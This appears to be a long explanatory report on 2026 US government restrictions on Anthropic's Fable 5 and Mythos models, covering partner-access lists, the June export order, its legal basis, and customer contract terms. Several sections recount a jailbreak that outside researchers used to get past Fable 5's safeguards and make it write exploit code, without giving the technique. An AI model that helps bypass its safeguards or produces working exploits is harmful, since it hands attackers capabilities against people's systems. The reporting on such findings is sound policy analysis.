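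Anthropic imposed this pause on itself, so it can end it. Customers waiting for its next model should watch for news about the company's filters, whereas those waiting for GPT-5.6 in June had to watch the government. The two kinds of delay can look identical from outside, and labs don't always distinguish them clearly. Google, for example, named both its own safeguards and the government's tests in the same announcement. A customer who needs a date should ask the lab who can end the delay and what has to happen first.

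The pause could also make approved-partner lists more important. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to organisations it has vetted. If it does, only members of its verification programmes would be able to use that model until the pause ends.

### Foreign companies and US federal agencies

Anthropic's June expansion gave organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, and the company intended to reach many more. Newer Mythos models then became harder to get abroad. In late June, the Commerce Department let more than 100 organisations, which Anthropic described as American, back onto Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only. A European power company that joined Glasswing in June could therefore have been two versions behind an American competitor by the autumn.

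An excluded bank loses more when a flaw is in its own software than when it is in software that others also use. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers can publish a repair, and a bank in Frankfurt can install it too. But JPMorganChase has no reason to search the Frankfurt bank's own payment system, and the Frankfurt bank cannot use the best model to search it. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so everyone who has not installed it needs to do so quickly. Infrastructure operators similarly benefit when their equipment suppliers are approved, and lose more when they depend on software they wrote themselves.

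There is a reasonable case for some restriction, because every additional organisation gives intruders another place to reach the model, and US officials wanted time to repair American systems. But neither is a strong reason to choose organisations by nationality. A foreign bank with strong security is a smaller risk than an American company with weak security, and American firms have branches, customers and suppliers abroad.

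The benefit of keeping foreign defenders out also shrinks as rival models improve. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Later that month, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Attackers can download an open Chinese model without anyone's approval, and the Frankfurt bank can download one too if its regulators allow it. Washington probably did not want the bank to rely on a Chinese model.

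Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and does not mention nationality in its description of the model. Foreign companies may therefore be eligible again, but an applicant outside the United States should confirm this before spending weeks on the paperwork.

American organisations were not guaranteed access either. On June 10, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks. Agencies were still waiting more than a month after the White House began drafting its guidance, while private companies in the US and abroad were already repairing their software. Anthropic had offered to help federal officials assess and reduce the risks from such models, so at least part of the obstacle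 was inside the government.

### What excluded organisations can do

The labs have published some of their criteria, but an applicant cannot predict the result from them:

- **Anthropic** said how damaging an attack on a typical Glasswing member would be. It did not publish the security requirements in its announcement.
- **OpenAI** lists the factors it considers for Daybreak, without saying how much each one counts.
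- **Google** says that it checks an applicant's security history and ethical record, without saying what would disqualify one.
- **The US government** has published no criteria for clearing partners.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, wanted a formal process instead of what he called "a one-off license process". But industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case it responded with export controls. The labs are therefore unlikely to argue publicly for a company left off the lists.

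A company can apply to all three programmes, since membership of one does not rule out another. Cisco and CrowdStrike, for example, were Glasswing launch partners and also joined Daybreak. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, and open-source maintainers can apply to Anthropic through its programme for them. A company that gets into none of the programmes can hire one of OpenAI's approved service firms, whose staff run the models and pass on the results. It can also use public models through Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs, although these models are weaker at this work than Mythos.

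A refusal is hard to challenge. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. But an applicant can ask whether the lab or the US government turned it down. Better security or a narrower request might change the lab's decision. If the US government refused, the applicant has no published standard to meet and is probably better off asking its own government to raise the matter with Washington.

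## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later in exchange for commitments that are only partly public. The trouble had begun before the order, with a list of approved partners.

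### The partner list

In the spring, Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that it wanted to give access to Mythos Preview, and the administration approved the list. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company that other outlets named denied having any.

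The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut the company off without being threatened. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials favored export controls before anyone told them of a flaw in the new model.

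### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general sale and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Nobody has published a written approval.

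On a June 11 call about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

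The two sides disagree about the morning of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

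The 90 minutes were therefore a deadline for Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. The order itself gave Anthropic no notice, though some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time the company had to comply with it.

Whether Anthropic refused the request is also in dispute. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios that it never refused to resolve the issue. Both may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic's officials argued that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same things, and an official who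 wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon would probably have taken this as a refusal.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's other models were unaffected. "Foreign national" here excludes lawful permanent residents, so an engineer on a work visa lost access while a green-card holder kept it, at least on paper.

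Anthropic had no reliable way to tell the two apart. A lab may know a customer's billing address and roughly where a connection comes from, but neither reveals immigration status. Many people also use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the restriction could cover sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that send requests to the model in the background.

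Cutting off everyone was the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that night, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Mythos 5 might have been an exception, because it had few users and Anthropic had vetted them. But each partner would still have had to exclude its own foreign staff within hours, and a mistake could have led to prosecution.

The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

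### What the government was worried about

Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had described one jailbreak verbally. After two weeks of tests, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

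Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The weakness of Fable 5's safeguards gave the government a better argument than the contents of the report did. Only those safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release, and outsiders had bypassed part of them within two days. An official told Axios that other labs' models did not meet the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that the first output obtained by bypassing the safeguards was harmless.

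That argument depends on how strong the safeguards were overall. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is fair, Commerce's experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

China was probably a separate concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military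 intelligence* (2026). Concern about China fits the quarrel over the partner list better than it fits Amazon's jailbreak. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce has not published that evaluation.

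### The bargain, June 13 to July 1

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic could not promise because security experts know of no model that meets that standard.

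The talks then expanded beyond fixing one flaw. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and jointly develop a way to decide when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown also took over as negotiator, meeting Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei kept his distance. The change reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story carried by Fortune (2026).

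Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list includes more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

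The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. That sequence makes sense if the main concern was who used the model, because Commerce could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. Including the partners' foreign staff also meant that a bank or power company did not have to divide its security team by nationality.

On June 30 a third letter lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on July 1, and said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

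### What Anthropic undertook

Anthropic published its commitments on June 30, and Lutnick's letter of the same day contains a shorter version. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes part of the letter from a copy seen by Reuters, and Spencer Fane summarises the rest.

| Undertaking | Anthropic's published version | Commerce letter | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
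| New safeguard | A filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases | Detect and address security risks proactively | How quickly Anthropic must fix the next flaw, and who decides that the fix is good enough |
| Early access | Government testing before broad release, for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | How many days, and whether Anthropic must wait for the results |
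| Reporting of misuse | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them | Inform the government of malicious activity | Deadlines, and whether reports identify customers |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams and computing power for government testing | Nothing in the published summaries | How much |
| Shared severity scale | Work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks | Nothing specific in the published summaries | Whether officials will use it |

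The new filter was the only item that dealt directly with Amazon's report, but it flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic sends those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government compromised too. It had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, but accepted one that nearly always stops a single known technique.

The other commitments will probably matter for longer. Anthropic acknowledged that some were not new, since it had worked with US testers for nearly two years. But in its statement it offered "expanded" early access to both models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working beside the evaluators. Executive Order 14409 had made such access voluntary ten days before the first letter, but for Anthropic it was now one of the conditions of keeping two products on sale.

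Anthropic's published early-access promise does not give US agencies an exclusive period. When the White House asked in September that those agencies test before the UK AI Security Institute, it was therefore asking for more than Anthropic had publicly promised in June.

Anthropic's undertakings also differ from ordinary voluntary commitments because Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The published parts of the letter don't define a breach, and Spencer Fane found no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The penalty is tied to the letter's vaguer wording, just as California's fines are tied to the vaguer of Anthropic's two safety documents. An official who thought Anthropic had been slow to report an attack would not need to show that it had missed a deadline.

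The bargain is only partly public. Anthropic's statement is available, and Bloomberg published the June 12 letter. Reporters and lawyers have quoted parts of the two later letters. The names on the June 26 list are not public, nor are any detailed terms that Anthropic and Commerce may have written down for the commitments. Accounts of the exchanges before the order, including the 90-minute deadline and the alleged refusal, come mostly from anonymous sources with an interest in the story.

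### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

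BIS used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Kessler told the House committee that these letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to require licences for chip exports to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. In Anthropic's case, BIS applied the same procedure to all foreign nationals worldwide.

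#### What counts as the export

Rozenshtein, a law professor who called the legal framework "facially plausible", shows that the government's case depends on what it treats as the export.

It is strongest for the model's weights, which are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when somebody uses Fable 5, so a control on them would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign engineers.

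A control on the model's answers would reach users. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working attack program might qualify, but most answers would not. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or which controlled items those outputs would help to build.

Commerce's position is weakest on access to the running model, which is what it actually restricted. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software count against that position, as does a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS lacked it. A government lawyer could fairly reply that legislators sometimes pass bills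 to settle a doubt, and that a bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence about existing law. But that reply doesn't account for BIS's own advice, which was still on its website in June.

Commerce's best answer is that if the safeguards can fail, any foreign user might obtain a dangerous answer, and only blocking all access is sure to prevent that. Rozenshtein notes that the legal question then depends on whether Fable 5's filters worked. CAISI's reported verdict on the filters is therefore awkward for Commerce in court as well as in public.

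#### Missing statutory authority

Each of the two authorities has a limit that the other seems to avoid. The military-intelligence rule allows a quick private letter but is limited to listed countries, and Anthropic's letter covered Canada and Britain. The emerging-technology provision has no such list, but in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the statute as requiring, and on what basis it could skip that process. Citing both provisions does not obviously remove either limit.

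Both points have counterarguments. An adversary's agents can sign up from Toronto as easily as from Beijing, and Anthropic itself has warned about distillation by Chinese labs, so a ban limited to China would miss some of the users it was meant to stop. The word "interim" also suggests that Congress expected Commerce to act sometimes before finishing a full rule. Kessler answered that no interagency review was required, but he was reportedly talking about "is informed" letters in general, so his answer does not settle what the emerging-technology statute requires.

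The regulations also exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible defense for Anthropic. It would help much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners had. Commerce could also answer that selling access to a program is different from disseminating it.

#### The First Amendment

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the models were "informational materials", which US sanctions law exempts from control.

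The sanctions argument looks like the weaker of the two, because Lutnick relied on a different statute that contains no such protection. On free speech, the government can answer that Anthropic sold a service and never published Fable 5's code, and that Commerce was trying to control what the service could do to other people's computers. But the order also stopped a French student from asking Fable 5 for help with an essay on tariffs, and that help was ordinary text. A judge who took the free-speech objection seriously would probably ask why Commerce hadn't restricted only the cyber functions.

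The statutory objections are stronger than the constitutional one because a court could accept them without deciding whether an AI model's output counts as speech. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave it grounds to argue that the case was moot. For any future use of this power, Mayer Brown suggests a more regular process, in which BIS would publish a temporary control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Congress could also create a shutdown power directly, as two House members proposed in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

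### What other labs could learn about refusing

Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the order but negotiated instead of suing. That was probably the right choice commercially, because even a lab with a good legal case can lose most of a model's commercial life while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic had its public model back in 19 days. When it sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, more than five months passed before Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down in late August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

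Officials wanted other companies to notice the order. Asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said labs had now seen that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they stayed outside the executive order's process. An official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

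The evidence that the threat changed behaviour is strongest for Anthropic. In the spring it added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list and told officials afterwards. After June 30 it withheld Mythos 5 from its foreign partners while it coordinated with the government, although no licence requirement prevented it from giving them access. In September it launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only. Anthropic may have had other reasons for caution, but it had become much less willing to act before informing the government.

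The evidence is thinner for the other labs. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, but it was already working with officials on that release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements in May, before the order. The most direct sign of fear is that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers over the summer in case it responded with export controls. But that wariness was about asking questions rather than refusing requests. No lab is known to have refused a request since, so nobody can compare how labs that refuse and labs that comply are treated.

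Another lab might also conclude that the danger was specific to Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But a White House official told Axios that the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". The source had a clear incentive to say so, but the claim is worth taking seriously because a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic far less than the order did.

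A lab preparing a launch can at least get any government clearance in writing and decide beforehand who may order a temporary pause. Being able to restrict a model to vetted organisations within an hour or two would also help, by giving the lab an option between full service and a complete shutdown. Anthropic has since begun setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

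Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy raised it with the White House. Unfortunately, the next company to find a flaw in another lab's model may tell only that lab, because companies now know that mentioning a flaw to an official can take the model off the market, including for themselves. Some Amazon employees lamented that they had never had the chance to use Fable 5.

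## What customer contracts promise when access is cut off

Anthropic's contracts left its business customers with nearly the whole cost of the June 12 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The standard terms of OpenAI, Google and Amazon would probably have done the same. The suppliers' terms differ more on notice, prepaid spending and the right to end the contract, and a buyer has a better chance of negotiating those.

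### The right to suspend service

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend any part of its service if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits providing it. Anthropic then owes nothing for the customer's losses, including lost profits. The terms are undated. This wording was online on November 23, 2026, but Anthropic can change it on 30 days' notice, so the June version may have been different.

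The June order covered only foreign nationals, so the law did not stop Anthropic from serving a customer whose staff were all American. Such a customer probably still could not have claimed that the suspension broke the contract. Anthropic needed only a reasonable belief that the law prohibited the service, and it had no quick way to tell who was using an account. The contract also lets it suspend service that would cause "a material increase in the cost" of providing it, and checking every user's immigration status would have been expensive.

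OpenAI had fewer grounds for suspending service under the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It could do so when the law required it, when the customer broke the rules, or in a security emergency. Neither rising costs nor a mere belief about the law was a ground, so an all-American customer would have had a better argument against suspension under that version. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, it also allows suspension where necessary to prevent harm.

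A government request, unlike an order, would not have let Anthropic rely on a legal prohibition. If it had withdrawn the models voluntarily on June 12, before the order arrived, it might have relied instead on another clause, which covers "a risk to or attack on" its services and arguably includes a jailbreak. But a lab that wants to be sure of its contractual position has some reason to wait for the order, even when a short voluntary pause would be better for everybody.

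European and British customers sign with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law. A customer might argue that a letter from the US Commerce Department is not "applicable law" for an Irish contract. That argument looks weak because the terms also forbid customers from giving anyone access that US law prohibits, and they let Anthropic suspend service when a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs.

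### The main terms compared

Companies that buy models through a cloud service also depend on the cloud company's terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets the uptime promise for Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* does the same for Google's Gemini models. AWS also has a general customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026 (AWS, 2026).

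| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Undated; online November 23, 2026 | Effective January 1, 2026 | Uptime terms modified May 19, 2026 | Uptime terms updated October 4, 2023 |
| Cut-off for legal reasons | If it reasonably believes the law prohibits service | If the law requires it | May make legally required changes without the usual notice | Immediately on notice, on grounds that include possible liability |
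| Events outside the supplier's control | No liability | No liability, but the customer must still pay | Uptime promise does not apply | Uptime promise does not apply |
| Uptime | Best effort on the standard service | 99.9% on premium services | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Refunds and credits | No liability for a suspension | Fees non-refundable, with limited exceptions | Credit of 10% to 50% of the month's bill | Credit of 10% to 100% of the month's charges |
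| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | For missed uptime, half the month's bill | Fees paid for the service concerned |

Anthropic caps its liability at 12 months' fees, but its terms also exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, the two losses a customer is most likely to face when it loses access to a model. OpenAI also excludes lost profits, though the May 2025 version of its terms made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

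Customers also have duties under export law. Anthropic's customers may not give access to anyone US law excludes. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for complying with export controls, according to wording quoted by ConductAtlas.

In its cloud terms, Google (2026) promises customers the longest notice, at least 12 months before it discontinues a service. It doesn't have to give this notice if it offers a "materially similar" replacement, and a newer model might count as one. Legal requirements and serious security risks are also exceptions. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, but it can end one immediately upon notice if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service.

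### What an 18-day outage is worth

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a day on one Gemini model and buys nothing else from Google, and the model is unavailable for 18 days of a 30-day month. The model's uptime is 40%, compared with the 99.5% Google promises. That promise allows 3.6 hours of downtime a month, so this outage is 120 times the limit.

If uptime falls below 95%, Google credits half of the month's bill. The company is billed $12,000 for only 12 days of use, so its credit is $6,000. Google applies the credit to future bills rather than paying it in cash.

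Because the credit is a share of the bill, customers who pay by use get less for a very long outage than for a short one:

| Days unavailable | Uptime | Month's bill | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | $29,000 | $7,250 (25%) |
| 2 | 93.3% | $28,000 | $14,000 (50%) |
| 18 | 40% | $12,000 | $6,000 (50%) |
| 30 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Google's uptime terms do not apply to errors "caused by factors outside of Google's reasonable control". A government order to stop serving the model would normally qualify, so none of the 18 days would count as downtime and the customer would get no credit. The customer could argue that Google brought the order on itself, for example by refusing to fix a known flaw, but it would have to prove what happened in negotiations it never saw.

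The customer might not get the credit even without that exclusion. Google counts only server failures, which return error codes in the 500s. A request to a withdrawn model may well return a code in the 400s, which indicates a problem with the request. A company that moves its work to another model also stops producing errors for Google to count.

Amazon offers a larger credit, 100% when uptime falls below 95%, or $12,000 in this example. But its uptime calculation excludes models that Amazon has removed, because it counts only requests to models "that are available on Amazon Bedrock". Amazon also treats any five minutes in which the customer sends no requests as fully available, so a customer that stopped trying to use an unavailable model for 18 days would have 100% uptime for that period.

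Anthropic's direct customers can claim even less. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes 99.5% uptime as a target for its Priority Tier. Anthropic no longer sells that tier, which excludes Mythos 5 and most of the company's newer models. By contrast, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime promise, even for GPT-6.2 Astra, in return for higher prices.

Customers who reserve capacity in advance have the most to lose. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers guaranteed capacity on one specific version of a model for at least 30 days. A unit for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day, or $22,500 for the minimum period, and an 18-day withdrawal would waste $13,500 of that. A customer paying by use would stop paying during the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* replaces Scale Tier for GPT-5.6 and later models, and also ties the reservation to a specific model. Anyone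 considering either plan would benefit from first asking whether the reservation can move to another model.

Google has since lowered its uptime promise to 95% for models that it designates for "shorter availability", according to the June 30, 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. This raises the permitted downtime for those models from 3.6 hours a month to 36.

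### What customers received in June 2026

Customers had no useful warning. Anthropic's terms require it only to make "reasonable efforts" to notify customers of a suspension in writing as soon as reasonably possible, so a same-day announcement probably met that requirement.

Many customers could switch to another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their promises to their own customers, their rules on handling data, or their industry's regulations required a new review. For instance, a bank that had spent weeks testing Fable 5 on loan documents could not assume that Opus 4.8 would make the same judgements.

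Companies that had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically were especially exposed, and some may not have known which of their systems used Fable 5. The firm recommended searching every system for model names, aliases and fallback rules, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced it. It also told clients to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models through a managed service, because they might otherwise keep using a controlled model without realising it.

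Anthropic's terms did not oblige it to compensate anyone for the shutdown. Customers who paid by usage owed nothing while they could not call the model, but they had to cover their own rerouting and retesting costs. A customer disputing this would have had to spend 45 days trying to settle informally before starting arbitration, while the shutdown lasted 18 days.

Cloud platform customers may have regained Fable 5 a little later than direct customers, because Anthropic restored its own services first. Nationality mattered only for Mythos 5, which came back just for selected American organisations.

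### Whether buyers changed suppliers

There is little evidence that the suspension drove customers away. In late June, Axios reported that use of open Chinese models had surged in the preceding weeks on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Chinese models held several of the top places on OpenRouter's leaderboard.

That is weak evidence, and Axios itself linked the surge to cost-cutting. "Recent weeks" may include time before June 12. OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to change models. A hospital with a year-long contract and a validated system cannot move so quickly. Better evidence would show where companies that had used Fable 5 moved their work, and whether they moved it back in July.

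Executives said the government's intervention mattered. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called it "one of the most important changes in the AI landscape" in four years. He was referring to its effect on competition between labs, and did not announce a change of supplier. Mark Pincus said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". He has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has an interest in fewer restrictions, but a customer could make the same complaint.

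### A buyer's checklist

The last column covers the suppliers' standard terms. Large customers often negotiate their own, and Anthropic's terms allow changes that both sides sign.

| Protection | What to do or ask for | What suppliers grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | Run real work on a second model regularly, and measure what gets worse | Anthropic promises no substitute model, though others stayed available in June |
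| Record of users | List each user's location, citizenship and permanent residence, including contractors, and every system that calls the model | Nothing; Anthropic and OpenAI leave much of export compliance to the customer |
| Notice | Same-day warning that identifies the models affected and whether the cause is an order or a request | Anthropic and OpenAI promise reasonable efforts to notify |
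| Narrow suspension | Continued service for users whom an order does not cover | OpenAI's May 2025 terms promised this kind of care only in security emergencies |
| Right to leave | Exit without penalty if a named model is gone for more than ten days | Anthropic's customers can end the contract at any time; OpenAI's have a limited right |
| Prepaid spending | A pause in charges, a longer term, or a transfer to another model | OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable; Google and AWS offer credits, with the exclusions above |

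A company that wants a fallback in case the government cuts off a model needs a different model. Buying Claude from both Anthropic and Amazon protects the company if one of them has a technical fault, but an order against Claude would apply to both. A model from a second American lab is safer, unless officials restrict every model above some level of ability. An open-weight model on the company's own computers is the hardest to take away because the company already has the weights, but it may perform worse, and a government could still make using it illegal.

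A company needs to take some care when collecting the record of users. The June order did not count permanent residents as foreign nationals, so relying on a list of passports would have excluded too many people. Employment law also limits how a company may treat staff based on citizenship, so it should get legal advice before asking them about it.

OpenAI's contract lets customers leave if an update seriously reduces what the service can do, but this right is of limited use. OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice. A customer notified on Friday, June 12 who gave notice the following Monday would have been free on July 15, two weeks after Fable 5 returned. It is unclear whether a forced withdrawal counts as an "update". Leaving may also be expensive for customers with a minimum spending commitment. Under the May 2025 version, ending the contract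 made the unpaid remainder due immediately, unless the customer was leaving "for cause".

The requests in the checklist cover who pays while a government order lasts, how quickly the customer hears of it, and whether the customer can go elsewhere. A supplier will answer most of them by pointing out that it cannot promise to defy a lawful order. That is true, and buyers should not ask for such a promise, but none of these requests requires a lab to break the law.

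The lab has a better objection to covering customers' losses. An order affects every customer on the same day, when the lab is already losing revenue from the model, so a promise to cover all their lost profits could ruin it. Buyers are unlikely to get that promise, and it would raise prices for everyone if they did. It is much more reasonable to ask a lab not to charge for reserved capacity it cannot supply, since the lab would give up only payment for a service it had not provided.

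Buyers should also ask for separate terms for cases where the government requests a withdrawal but doesn't order it. A lab that agrees to such a request may be acting responsibly, but the law doesn't require it to withdraw the model. A fair clause would let the lab pause the model immediately but require it to credit affected customers until service returns or a binding order arrives.

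## Terms of use for defence and intelligence agencies

When a government buys a model, the dispute is over what it may do with the model rather than who may use it. The US Defense Department wants its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Department responded by excluding Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to a contract for classified systems.

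### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work without the filters that can block an ordinary customer's request. Its terms were also looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. However, they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

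At first the Department did not treat those bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

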